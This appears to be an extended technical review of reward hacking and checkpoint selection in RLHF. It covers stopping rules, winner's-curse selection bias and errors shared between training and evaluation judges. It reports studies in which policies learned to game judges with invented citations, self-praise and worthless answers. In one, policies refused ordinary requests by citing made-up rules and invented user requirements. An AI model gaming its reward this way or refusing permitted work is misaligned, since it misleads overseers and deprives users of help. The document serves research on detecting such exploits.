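A KL limit also may not carry over to a model of another size. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with a method that rewards variety in the output and doesn't penalize distance from the initial policy. KL distance grew steadily in the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-weight models without immediate collapse, but similar distances in the 2.8-billion-weight model came with severe overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found almost the same peak for two policy sizes, so the evidence conflicts, though the training methods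 were different. A KL limit is easiest to justify for repeated runs of the same recipe on the same model.

### EvalStop: a test on simulated runs

*EvalStop* (2026) tests a rule that ends a training job after k consecutive falls in its evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. The rule is meant for cloud platforms where many customers' jobs share the same processors, so ending one job frees processors for others.

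The test took place entirely in a simulator, with 200 jobs at a time. In the main setting, 80 percent of the jobs were reinforcement learning runs sharing 64 processors. Of these runs, 60 percent were "hacking" runs, whose evaluation score peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. The other 40 percent were "healthy" runs, whose score kept rising to the end, apart from noise. The rule had access to the scores but not the labels, and it normally checked a run after every 15 percent of its length.

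The researchers compared k = 2 with two simpler rules. One stopped every run at 65 percent of its length, in the middle of the range where the peaks occurred. The other stopped a run when its training loss levelled off.

| Rule | Stopped runs that were hacking (precision) | Hacking runs stopped (recall) | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point at 65% | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
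| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The fixed rule's precision simply matches the share of hacking runs. When the researchers lowered that share to 20 percent, the fixed rule's precision fell to 20 percent, while the two-decline rule's was still 89 percent. Adding the two-decline rule to the scheduler also cut average completion time by 9 percent and wasted computing by 22 percent.

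The paper describes the false positives as a share of healthy reinforcement learning runs. This can't be right for the fixed rule, which stops all of those runs and so should have a false positive rate of 100 percent. The figures fit if the total includes the fifth of jobs that used other training methods. In that case, the two-decline rule stopped a little over 2 percent of the healthy reinforcement learning runs, which is still low.

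The rule became less accurate gradually as noise in the scores increased. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, the rule made no mistakes. At 0.05, which the researchers consider the upper end of realistic noise, precision was 91 percent and recall was 89 percent. At 0.12, which is larger than the smallest falls in the simulation, precision was 81 percent and recall was 70 percent.

The results also depend heavily on k. About 96 of the 200 jobs were probably hacking runs. The results table lists 93 stopped jobs for k = 2, 57 for k = 3, 2 for k = 4 and none for k = 5. For k = 1 it lists 127, so at least 30 of those stops were probably mistakes, although the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about this number. Higher values of k miss hacking runs because the score peaks around 65 percent of the way through the run and is checked only every 15 percent, which leaves two or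 three checks in which it can fall.

More frequent checks can save more time. With k = 2, checking after every 5 percent of the run cut average completion time by 23 percent, while checking after every 30 percent saved almost no time. The table for this comparison leaves out false positives, which would probably rise with more checks, so a developer should choose k and the spacing of checkpoints together.

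All of these curves are synthetic, and the study treats the evaluation score as the truth. It defines a hacking run as one whose evaluation score falls, so it can't test what happens when a mistaken judge keeps giving high scores to a policy that is getting worse, or lowers its scores for one that is improving. The noise was also independent from one check to the next. The researchers say the main validation still missing is replaying the rule on records of real training runs.

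The paper is probably a workshop contribution. It appears in the 2026 listings of ICML, a major machine learning conference, without a named track. Its subtitle includes the phrase "world feedback", which is also the theme of ICML's *RLxF* workshop, but neither the listing nor the workshop's call for papers confirms the connection. According to the call, the workshop's proceedings are non-archival.

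### Ending the run with a different signal

When a developer stops training after repeated declines in the frozen judge's score, the scores determine both which checkpoint is chosen as best and how many checkpoints there are to choose from. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a measure that is good for choosing a checkpoint is also good for deciding when to stop.

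They trained classifiers on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, always for the full planned length, and recorded validation and test scores after every epoch. From these scores, they worked out which checkpoint a developer would have kept after the full run, and which one after stopping early with a patience of 20 epochs. For each checkpoint, they calculated how far its test score fell below the run's best test score, as a percentage of that best score.

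The table below covers networks trained on the tabular datasets with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. It gives the shortfall that only one run in twenty exceeded. Macro-F1 measures how well a network classifies, with every class weighted equally.

| Goal | Validation measure | Choosing after the full run | Also ending the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |
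| Accuracy | Cross-entropy | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |
| Macro-F1 | Cross-entropy | 31.2% | 33.5% |

After a full run, choosing by the measure the developer cared about worked better than choosing by cross-entropy. When that measure was also used to end the run, it usually did worse than cross-entropy, but the effect depended on the training loss. On images, with the same training loss, the shortfall for macro-F1 was 2.1 percent whether or not macro-F1 was also used to end the run. With a different training loss, using it to end the run raised the shortfall from 3.7 to 97.2 percent.

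The short patience probably caused some of the damage. The tabular runs could last 20,000 epochs, and a tie did not count as an improvement. Accuracy changes only when a prediction flips between right and wrong, so it can easily stay the same for 20 epochs while the network slowly improves. Apicella and colleagues did not vary the patience, and they warn against assuming their results apply to language tasks or to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A judge's mean score over hundreds of prompts should also move more smoothly than accuracy on a small dataset.

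Even so, the result is a reason to use the frozen judge only to choose among checkpoints and to end the run with a separate rule, such as a fixed training budget or a KL limit. Apicella and colleagues suggest studying this kind of separation in future work.

Some researchers already use other signals to end runs. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) abandon bad settings early by ending a trial if, for k steps in a row, KL distance grows too fast, the training reward falls too fast, or the reward stays at zero. In one comparison, removing these rules lowered the resulting model's accuracy from 88.2 to 86.4 percent. The rules suit runs that are failing outright, but they would often miss overoptimization, in which the training reward keeps rising and KL distance may grow at an ordinary pace.

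*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead ends the run when a detector finds signs that the policy is exploiting the training judge. With an ordinary reward model and a policy with 7 billion weights, GPT-4 rated the resulting responses better than those produced using a KL penalty. The researchers also used GPT-4 to identify exploitation, so a weakness in GPT-4 could affect both the detector's apparent accuracy and the measured benefit of stopping.

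## How choosing the highest score selects the judge's errors

A checkpoint can have the highest frozen-judge score because its responses are the best, or because the judge overrates them by more than it overrates the others. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring checkpoint usually gets some of each. It helps to split the score into three parts:

J = Q + B + ε

J is the frozen judge's mean score for a checkpoint on a particular set of prompts. Q is target quality and B is the judge's bias, as before. ε is sampling noise from using a limited number of prompts and randomly drawn responses. If the developer picks the checkpoint in advance, ε is zero on average.

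Suppose careful raters would give a checkpoint 6.0. The judge gives extra credit for a confident tone, so its mean score over unlimited prompts would be 6.3. On the developer's 500 prompts, the mean is 6.4. Then Q = 6.0, B = 0.3 and ε = 0.1. If the developer scores the checkpoint again on new prompts, the mean will probably be close to 6.3, but adding more prompts won't bring it down to 6.0 because the judge will still give extra credit for the tone.

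The three parts also show how much quality the developer can lose. Call the chosen checkpoint c and the checkpoint with the highest target quality a. Since c has the highest score,

Q(c) + B(c) + ε(c) ≥ Q(a) + B(a) + ε(a),

and rearranging gives

Q(a) − Q(c) ≤ [B(c) − B(a)] + [ε(c) − ε(a)].

The lost quality can't exceed the amount by which the judge's errors favour c over a. An error that affects both checkpoints equally doesn't change which one is chosen, but it remains in the score the developer reports. The reported score can therefore be badly wrong even when the choice is nearly right.

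### The highest of many noisy scores

If a judge has no bias and several checkpoints are equally good, each score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the developer keeps the highest one, which is probably too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for decisions of all kinds, such as choosing between investments by their estimated value. In its simplest example, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

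The excess grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, m. The table assumes that the checkpoints are equally good and that the errors in their mean scores are independent and normally distributed, with standard error σ.

| Checkpoints (m) | Average excess of the highest score | Upper bound, σ√(2 log m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.18σ |
| 6 | 1.27σ | 1.89σ |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 2.45σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
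| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |

The bound in the last column takes only a few steps to derive:

1. For any positive number λ, e^(λ × the largest error) is no larger than the sum of e^(λε) over all m errors, because the largest error is one of them.
2. For a bell-curve error, e^(λε) averages e^(λ²σ²/2), so the sum averages m times that.
3. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Taking logarithms, λ times the average largest error is at most log m + λ²σ²/2.
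4. Dividing by λ and setting λ = √(2 log m)/σ, which gives the tightest result, leaves σ√(2 log m).

None of these steps requires the errors to be independent, so the bound holds for checkpoints from a single run, whose errors are certainly related.

In the earlier example with 400 prompts, σ was 0.05. The winner among 20 equally good checkpoints is then overrated by about 0.09 on average if the errors are independent, and by at most 0.12 on average even if they aren't. With 1,600 prompts, these figures halve. By the inequality above, if the judge is unbiased, the average quality lost to noise is no more than the average amount noise adds to the winner's score. With 400 prompts, that loss is therefore also at most 0.12.

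### Why the excess is usually smaller

Checkpoints are rarely all equally good. If one is far better than the rest, it will get the highest score despite the noise, and the error in its score will be zero on average. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper replaced some figures that came from a faulty simulation, but the expected disappointment still shrank as the true values moved apart.

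Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, turned this into a general bound. Whatever rule the developer uses to choose, the average excess is at most

σ√(2I),

where I is the mutual information between the choice and the scores. Roughly, I measures how much the choice depends on the noise in the scores. If the developer decides in advance to stop at a certain KL distance and only then scores the checkpoint, I is zero and there is no selection bias.

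When the developer simply takes the highest score, I is the entropy of the choice:

I = Σ p · log(1/p)

Here p is the probability that a given checkpoint would win if the developer repeated the scoring with new prompts. If all m checkpoints are equally likely to win, I is log m, which gives the bound in the table. If one checkpoint always wins, I is zero.

In the invented run with six checkpoints, suppose checkpoint 4 would win 80 percent of such repetitions and checkpoint 3 the other 20 percent. The entropy is 0.50, so the bound is 1.00σ, down from 1.89σ for six equal checkpoints. The bound depends on how many checkpoints score close to the top, so saving ten more from the ruined end of the run would not change it, because none of them would ever win.

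Russo and Zou simulated a choice among 1,000 noisy estimates, only one of which had a true value above zero. As that value rose from one to four standard deviations, both the bias of the highest estimate and the bound fell. They call the bias the winner's curse, a common name for the tendency of a study's most impressive result to shrink when someone repeats the study.

Correlated errors also reduce the excess. Scoring every checkpoint on the same prompts gives their scores a shared error. This error doesn't affect which checkpoint scores highest, and it averages to zero over many sets of prompts, so only the part of the error that differs between checkpoints contributes to the average excess. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average excess is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent errors. With a correlation of 0.75, the average excess for 20 equally good checkpoints falls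 from 1.87σ to 0.93σ.

In a real run, neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and responses, so their errors should be more closely related than those of distant ones. Saving checkpoints twice as often adds many near-copies and few new chances for a lucky score. The entropy doesn't capture this, because equally good checkpoints are still equally likely to get the highest score when their errors are closely related, so I is still log m. To get a tighter bound, the developer has to subtract the shared error first and use the smaller σ of what remains.

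### When noise spoils the choice

So far noise has mostly inflated the reported score. It can also lead to a worse model, as Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They worked with simple classifiers that have a few settings. People usually tune these by trying different values and keeping those with the lowest error on held-out examples.

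Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each and gradually adjusted a model's settings to reduce the estimated error. On average, the estimate fell throughout. The true error also fell for the first 30 to 40 steps, but then slowly rose because the later adjustments fitted peculiarities of the 64 examples. Overoptimizing a training judge produces the same pattern, but here the optimization acts on the measure used to choose the settings.

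They also conclude that low variance in the measure used to choose settings is at least as important as the absence of bias. A measure that is wrong by the same amount everywhere still leads to the right settings, whereas noise in an unbiased measure can lead to almost any choice. In one experiment, they repeated the choice with 100 different validation sets. With 64 examples per set, the resulting classifiers ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted. With 256, the choices clustered around the best settings, and most of those that missed still worked well because a broad range of settings performed nearly as well as the best.

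The danger grows with the number of settings the developer can adjust. On 13 standard datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that used one scale for all input features with a version that used a separate scale for each. The flexible version can imitate the simple one, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse, but the simple version had significantly lower test error on most of the datasets. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, the flexible version scored better on the tuning measure, yet its test error was 22.8 percent, against 16.7 percent for the simple one.

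Choosing a checkpoint from a single run is much safer than this because the developer adjusts only the stopping point, and quality changes smoothly with it near the peak. Using the same judge to choose among many runs with different settings is more like the case of Cawley and Talbot's flexible classifier.

### Bias that grows with distance

More prompts reduce noise but leave bias untouched. With unlimited prompts, the frozen judge's curve is Q + B, and at its peak the slope is zero:

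Q′ + B′ = 0, so Q′ = −B′.

Q′ and B′ are the rates at which quality and bias change with the distance d. If the judge's bias is growing at the peak, B′ is positive and Q′ must be negative. Quality is therefore already falling when the judge's score reaches its maximum, so a developer who stops there stops too late.

In the earlier example with Q = d(1 − 0.4 log d), a bias of 0.1d moved the judge's peak from 20 to 33 nats. Stopping at the later peak lowers quality by only about 0.07, but the reported score overstates quality by 0.58, more than eight times as much. In the example with 20 checkpoints and 400 prompts, noise added at most 0.12 to the winner's score. With errors of these sizes, adding prompts reduces the noise, which is a smaller error than the bias.

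These are invented numbers, but the same reasoning works for any quality curve of the form d(α − β log d) and any bias of the form bd. Adding the bias replaces α with α + b, so the judge's peak is at

d* · e^(b/β),

where d* is the distance at which quality peaks. The chosen checkpoint keeps a fraction (1 − b/β) · e^(b/β) of the best quality. The error in the reported score is (b/β) · e^(b/β) times the best quality.

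| b/β | KL distance, relative to the best | Share of the best quality kept | Error in the reported score, relative to the best quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 0.22 | 83% | −35% |
| −0.25 | 0.61 | 97% | −19% |
| 0.25 | 1.65 | 96% | +32% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 82% | +82% |
| 0.75 | 4.48 | 53% | +159% |

*Calculated from the formulas, for illustration only.*

When b/β is small, the lost quality is proportional to its square, while the overstatement in the reported score is proportional to b/β itself. Halving a small bias therefore cuts the lost quality to about a quarter but only halves the overstatement. This happens because the quality curve is flat near its peak, so it also applies to other smooth curves. The lost quality is no longer small as b approaches β, as in the earlier example with a bias of 0.4.

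The rows with negative values describe a judge that increasingly underrates the policy. Suppose the policy learns to answer in compact tables, which the human raters find clearer, but the judge gives lower scores to anything unlike the prose it learned from. The judge's bias becomes more negative as the policy moves away from its starting point, so its score peaks while quality is still rising.

If the quality curve has roughly this shape, overshooting the peak lowers quality more than stopping short of it, so a developer who has to guess which way the judge is wrong should prefer to stop early.

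### Bias that jumps or varies

The formulas assume bias grows steadily. A policy may instead discover a trick partway through the run, such as an ending the judge always overrates. Suppose the judge is unbiased until d = 8, where the policy learns the trick and the judge's score jumps by 1.0. The score peaks at 1.79 and falls to about 1.35 before the jump raises it to 2.35, the highest of the run. A developer who picks the highest score from the whole run would keep the checkpoint at d = 8, where quality is about a quarter below its best.

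A late recovery in the judge's score may therefore be a real improvement that early stopping would have missed, or it may mean that the policy has found a weakness in the frozen judge. In this example, a developer who stopped after a few declines would have done better than one who waited. Reading a sample of responses from before and after the recovery may help to tell which happened, since a trick that raises the mean score by a whole point has to appear in many responses.

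Bias can also vary from checkpoint to checkpoint without any trend, as the policy picks up and drops habits. The winner's curse then applies to B as it does to ε. Suppose that 20 checkpoints are equally good and that their biases vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. Even with unlimited prompts, the winner's bias is about 0.09 above the average bias. If the developer scores the winner again on new prompts, the same judge will give it the same inflated score. Agreement between the two scores therefore rules out noise as the reason the checkpoint won, but not the judge's bias.

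### How large the effect is in practice

The best measurement of selection bias from noise comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) examined 75 completed runs, most of them on mathematics, each with 10 to 31 checkpoints. They graded answers against a key, so their results show the effect of noise without a judge's bias.

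They randomly split the test questions in half and picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half. They then compared it with the final checkpoint of the same run on each half, and averaged the results over 200 random splits. On the half used for choosing, the chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points more accurate than the final one. On the other half, it was only 0.05 points more accurate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.34. Almost all of the apparent gain came from choosing and measuring on the same questions.

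The measured gap between the halves, 1.29 points, is plausible given the theory above. In most runs each half had about 660 questions, so a model that answers three-quarters of them correctly has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The highest-scoring of 11 equally good checkpoints with independent errors would then be overrated by about 2.7 points. Correlated errors and real differences between checkpoints would both make the gap smaller than that, though the data don't show how much each contributed.

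Chang and colleagues also tested choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on a separate validation set. More validation data improved the choice, but gave little or no advantage over using the final checkpoint. In 60 mathematical runs, the checkpoint chosen with only 32 examples was on average 0.31 points worse than the final one, although the confidence interval included zero. Using all of the roughly 310 examples improved the chosen checkpoint by 0.32 points, which brought it level with the final one. In 12 new runs on commonsense questions, going from 32 to 1,024 examples improved the chosen checkpoint by 0.87 points, but its advantage over the final one was only 0.09 points and could have been zero.

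Choosing a checkpoint can still be worthwhile in reinforcement learning. In these fine-tuning runs, the final checkpoint was about as good as any other that the researchers could identify, so there was little to gain from choosing. There is much more to gain when a run goes badly wrong. In the runs by Yang and colleagues, the stronger judge's score on science questions fell by about 22 points from its peak, so a selection bias of a point or so would hardly affect the decision to return to an earlier checkpoint.

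For reinforcement learning, an appendix to *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives a rougher measurement. The paper compares four ways of deciding where a model should branch off and try another continuation of a solution. It covers 24 training runs on mathematics and programming problems, with validation every 20 steps. Since a maximum over training is a known source of optimistic bias, the researchers recalculated their results under three rules:

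- Use the single checkpoint with the best average over all the benchmarks.
- Use each benchmark's own best checkpoint, which can mean three different checkpoints for one run.
- Use the checkpoint at a fixed number of steps, the same for every run in a group.

Choosing a separate checkpoint for each benchmark raised the average by 0.52 points over using a single best checkpoint. This could not have lowered the average, because the average of several maximums is never lower than the maximum of the averages. Compared with the fixed number of steps, the gain was 1.98 points for the existing branching methods and 1.71 points for the new ones. The wording suggests that these two gains also come from using separate checkpoints. If so, a single best checkpoint gained about 1.3 points over the fixed number of steps.

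These gains mix real improvement with selection bias. A run that was past its peak at the fixed step had a better checkpoint earlier. But the researchers chose checkpoints and reported results on the same validation problems, and one benchmark had only 30 problems, so part of the gain must be luck. We can't tell how much without a second set of problems. As in the fine-tuning study, the scores came from answer keys and program tests, so using a judge would add its own bias to the selection bias.

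The researchers point out that choosing the best checkpoint raised the existing methods' scores slightly more than the new methods' scores, so it can't explain why the new methods came out ahead. This is a fair argument for the larger differences, but smaller ones were less robust. In mathematics with one of the models, one new method beat the other by 23.3 to 22.2 when each used its best checkpoint, but both scored 21.2 at the fixed number of steps.

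Selection bias can also affect studies of how well selection works. Apicella and colleagues measured selection rules against the best test score in each run, which they caution is only the best score observed and not a true optimum. On the tabular datasets it could be the highest of as many as 20,000 noisy scores, so it was probably too high, and some of the shortfall they attributed to the rules was an advantage no rule could have obtained on new data.

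## When the frozen judge shares the training judge's weaknesses

The frozen judge's scores never enter the reward, so training doesn't directly push the policy towards that judge's mistakes. It can still do so indirectly when both judges make the same mistake, because exploiting that mistake in the training judge also inflates the frozen judge's scores.

Suppose both judges give credit for citations without checking them. The policy learns to invent citations because the training judge rewards them, and the frozen judge's score rises as well. If only the training judge had this weakness, the developer would see its score rise without the frozen judge's.

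Let E be the shared error in the two mean scores, and let B₁ and B₂ be the errors that only the training judge or only the frozen judge makes. Leaving out noise,

Training judge's score = Q + E + B₁

Frozen judge's score = Q + E + B₂

The gap between the scores is B₁ − B₂. The shared error E cancels out, so the gap gives no information about it. Two judges that agree may both be right or both be wrong in the same way.

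The peak rule is good at rejecting tricks that work only on the training judge, because these don't raise the frozen judge's score. Tricks that work on both judges do raise it, so among checkpoints of equal quality, the rule favours the one that fools both judges best.

### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious source of shared weaknesses is common training data. If the crowdworkers who compared responses preferred a confident tone, two reward models trained on separate halves of their comparisons will both learn to reward it. Judges from the same model family can also have the same gaps in knowledge, so that both miss the same false claim about a drug. The weaknesses should overlap even more when one judge was trained to imitate the other.

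Judges with different origins can also share errors. For example, almost any set of comparisons will teach a judge to prefer longer responses. If two judges from different companies have the same instructions, both will overlook whatever the instructions leave out.

A policy may find the errors that both judges share before it finds others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added one known bias, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise, to a training judge in each of eight runs. The policies exploited the bias in six runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. They tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature had often appeared in successful answers early in training. Features that accompany good answers are probably also the ones that two separately built judges have both learned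 to reward.

### How a shared error delays the peak

In the running example, target quality is Q = d(1 − 0.4 log d). Suppose the training judge's score is simply d. Its error is then the difference between the two, 0.4d log d. If the frozen judge shares a fraction f of this error and makes no others, its score is

d(1 − 0.4 log d) + f × 0.4d log d = d(1 − 0.4(1 − f) log d).

This is the original formula with β reduced from 0.4 to 0.4(1 − f), so the frozen judge's peak is at

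d = e^(1/(0.4(1 − f)) − 1).

| Share of the training judge's error (f) | KL distance at the frozen-judge peak (nats) | Frozen judge's score there | Target quality there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 10% | 35 | 2.13 | 1.71 |
| 20% | 70 | 2.68 | 1.26 |
| 30% | 171 | 3.66 | −0.37 |

*Calculated from the formula, for illustration only.*

If a frozen judge shares only 30 percent of the training judge's error, the checkpoint where its score peaks is worse than the initial policy. At 50 percent, the score peaks at almost 3,000 nats, so it would still be rising at the end of any realistic run.

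Gao and colleagues found that β was also lower with larger training judges. A late, high peak can therefore mean either that the training judge is good or that the frozen judge resembles it, and we can't tell which from the shape of the curve.

The formula assumes that the shared fraction stays constant. In a real run, the policy might find a shared weakness only after an ordinary peak. The frozen judge's score would then jump, as in the earlier example of a trick at d = 8.

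### A policy that fooled the gold-standard judge

Liu and colleagues found a severe case of shared error while studying which judges train the best policies. Their gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored roughly 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, writing out its reasoning before each score. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models as judges on these scores.

The non-reasoning judges, which had up to 14 billion weights, learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges, which had up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and scores, a method known as distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning, which mainly fixed formatting mistakes. The policies started from three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) and trained for up to 1,200 steps.

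With non-reasoning judges, the gold-standard score rose and then collapsed, as is familiar. Larger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak, but none prevented the collapse. A KL penalty, which the researchers tried at four strengths with the largest judge and the Llama policy, didn't prevent it either. If a developer had used gpt-oss-120b as the frozen judge in these runs, the peak rule would have helped them return to a checkpoint from before the collapse.

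With the 4- and 8-billion-weight reasoning judges, the gold-standard score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, without collapsing. The peak rule would have kept a checkpoint from late in the run.

By step 1,100, the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-weight reasoning judge was refusing ordinary requests. It justified each refusal with an invented rule and added text praising its own response. The researchers inspected 100 examples and consistently found this strategy. In one published example, a user asks for an essay about habits. The gold-standard judge's reasoning treats the invented rule as valid, identifies nothing adversarial and gives the response the top score of 9.

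The judge's instructions already called for very low scores on adversarial responses. The researchers tried several times to strengthen the instructions against this particular pattern, but the judge still missed it. These policies were excellent by the experiment's own definition of target quality, though a developer who read even a few responses would have known they were not.

The curves plot scores against training steps, and the main runs had no KL penalty. It is therefore unclear how far the policies had moved when the gold-standard score began to climb quickly, or whether a KL limit would have stopped them in time.

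### The role of distillation

Liu and colleagues tested what the imitated reasoning contributed by training some reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding them for scores close to the gold-standard judge's. They also gave a non-reasoning judge lists of criteria written by the gold-standard judge. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge on ordinary responses (100 is perfect) and what then happened to the policies.

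| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with criteria | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

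*B = billion weights.*

A judge's agreement on ordinary responses didn't predict whether its policies would fool the gold-standard judge. The two 4-billion-weight reasoning judges differed in agreement by less than a point, but only the distilled one led to policies that fooled the gold-standard judge. The 14-billion-weight judge with criteria had the highest agreement, and its policies fooled only the training judge. A developer therefore can't rule out a serious shared error by comparing two judges on a standard test set, because the set can't include the responses that matter, which no model has written yet.

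Distillation may have passed on the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Or the distilled judges may have been harder to fool, in which case simple tricks would fail and the policy would keep searching until it found one that also worked on stronger judges. Other results fit this second explanation. When the researchers distilled much shorter reasoning, averaging 43 tokens per response instead of 982, the policies went back to fooling mainly the training judge. The gold-standard score also declined when the distilled judges had only 1.7 billion weights. None of the experiments separates the two explanations, and both could be right.

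The difference between the two explanations hardly matters when choosing a frozen judge. Under the first, the model that taught the training judge is a poor choice. Under the second, a better training judge leaves fewer exploits, but they are more likely to work on the frozen judge too.

### Exploits that transfer to other judges

The Llama policy's strategy also worked outside the experiment, on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which a language model compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the prompts differed from those in training. On creative writing, the policy won 89.6 percent of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which put it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. On difficult technical prompts with a different baseline, it won only 39.1 percent.

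A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of responses, won 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the difficult prompts. Its responses included invented requirements, along with statements that the responses met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the requirements as the user's own and marked down the other response for missing them.

These results show that a shared error doesn't require a common training set or identical instructions. They are weaker evidence about judges from different companies, because OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, and the researchers didn't use the benchmark's other default judge, Gemini 2.5. The transfer was also uneven. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did less well on the benchmark, which the researchers attribute to the different starting models.

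In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the training score was a clean judge's score plus half a point whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The clean judge works like a frozen judge that is certain not to share the added bias. In the six runs where the model exploited that bias, the clean score levelled off or fell while the training score kept rising. The clean judge may still have had other weaknesses, since the researchers use it only as a practical reference for quality.

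After training on an instruction-following dataset, the policy that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test, below the initial policy's 31.7. But on Arena-Hard it scored 10.5, above the initial policy's 10.3 and the 8.5 of a policy trained without the bias. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge rewards the same habits, but they didn't test this.

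Their other results suggest such transfer is far from automatic. Self-praise learned on a medical dataset lowered the Arena-Hard score from 10.3 to 8.5. On a writing benchmark, every policy that had exploited a bias scored below both the initial policy and the corresponding policy trained without the bias.

### Predicting which exploits two judges share

Whether an exploit transfers depends on how readily each judge accepts it, and a developer can measure this before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare an answer to a mathematical problem with a reference solution. They collected 14 types of worthless answer, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, and measured how often each of seven judges accepted each type as correct. They then calculated the exposure:

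Exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of responses per training step, p is the probability that the starting policy produces the pattern, and FPR, the judge's false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewards the pattern earns per step at the start of training.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone correctly predicted that pattern in only 6. The researchers had to plant the patterns during earlier fine-tuning, however, because the original small model produced one in only 19 of 174,760 responses.

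The study did not test transfer directly, but its measurements show how it could work. One judge, R1-Distill-Verifier, accepted the single symbol on 63 percent of problems and the opening phrase on 61 percent. The original model, before fine-tuning, accepted them on 13 and 37 percent. Suppose a developer trains against the fine-tuned judge and uses the original model as the frozen judge. Suppose also that the policy initially solves 17 percent of the problems, that both judges grade those early answers correctly, and that the policy eventually gives the same worthless answer to every problem.

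| Worthless answer | True accuracy | Training judge's acceptance rate | Frozen judge's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single symbol | 17% → 0% | 17% → 63% | 17% → 13% |
| Opening phrase | 17% → 0% | 17% → 61% | 17% → 37% |

*False-positive rates from Lyu and colleagues; the scenario is invented.*

In the first case, the frozen judge's score falls, so the peak rule works. In the second, the score more than doubles while accuracy drops to zero. Whether two judges share an error can therefore depend on the exploit, even when one judge is a direct descendant of the other.

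A developer could use the same measurements to choose a frozen judge with low false-positive rates on the patterns that have the highest exposure under the training judge. Some judges do much better than others, and the most robust one in the study, xVerify, accepted none of the 14 patterns on more than 0.4 percent of problems. However, the check covers only known patterns and only the first exploit. In several of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second pattern, which the judge accepted more often, later replaced the first.

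### Different judges with the same checklist

Using judges from several companies should reduce shared error. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 that took no part in training. The panel graded the policies' answers to medical and science questions using the same checklists as the training judge, which was either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b.

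At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and didn't trend upwards. Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained against the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained against the strong judge was still improving at its last checkpoint.

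The two training judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit for partly meeting a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted something on roughly the right topic. The researchers conclude that these are general difficulties of grading against a checklist. The similarity suggests that judges of different strength can have related weaknesses, but it doesn't show that they fail on the same answers. Both training judges also came from OpenAI. The count includes only mistakes that the whole panel caught, so it leaves out errors that the panel shared with the training judge.

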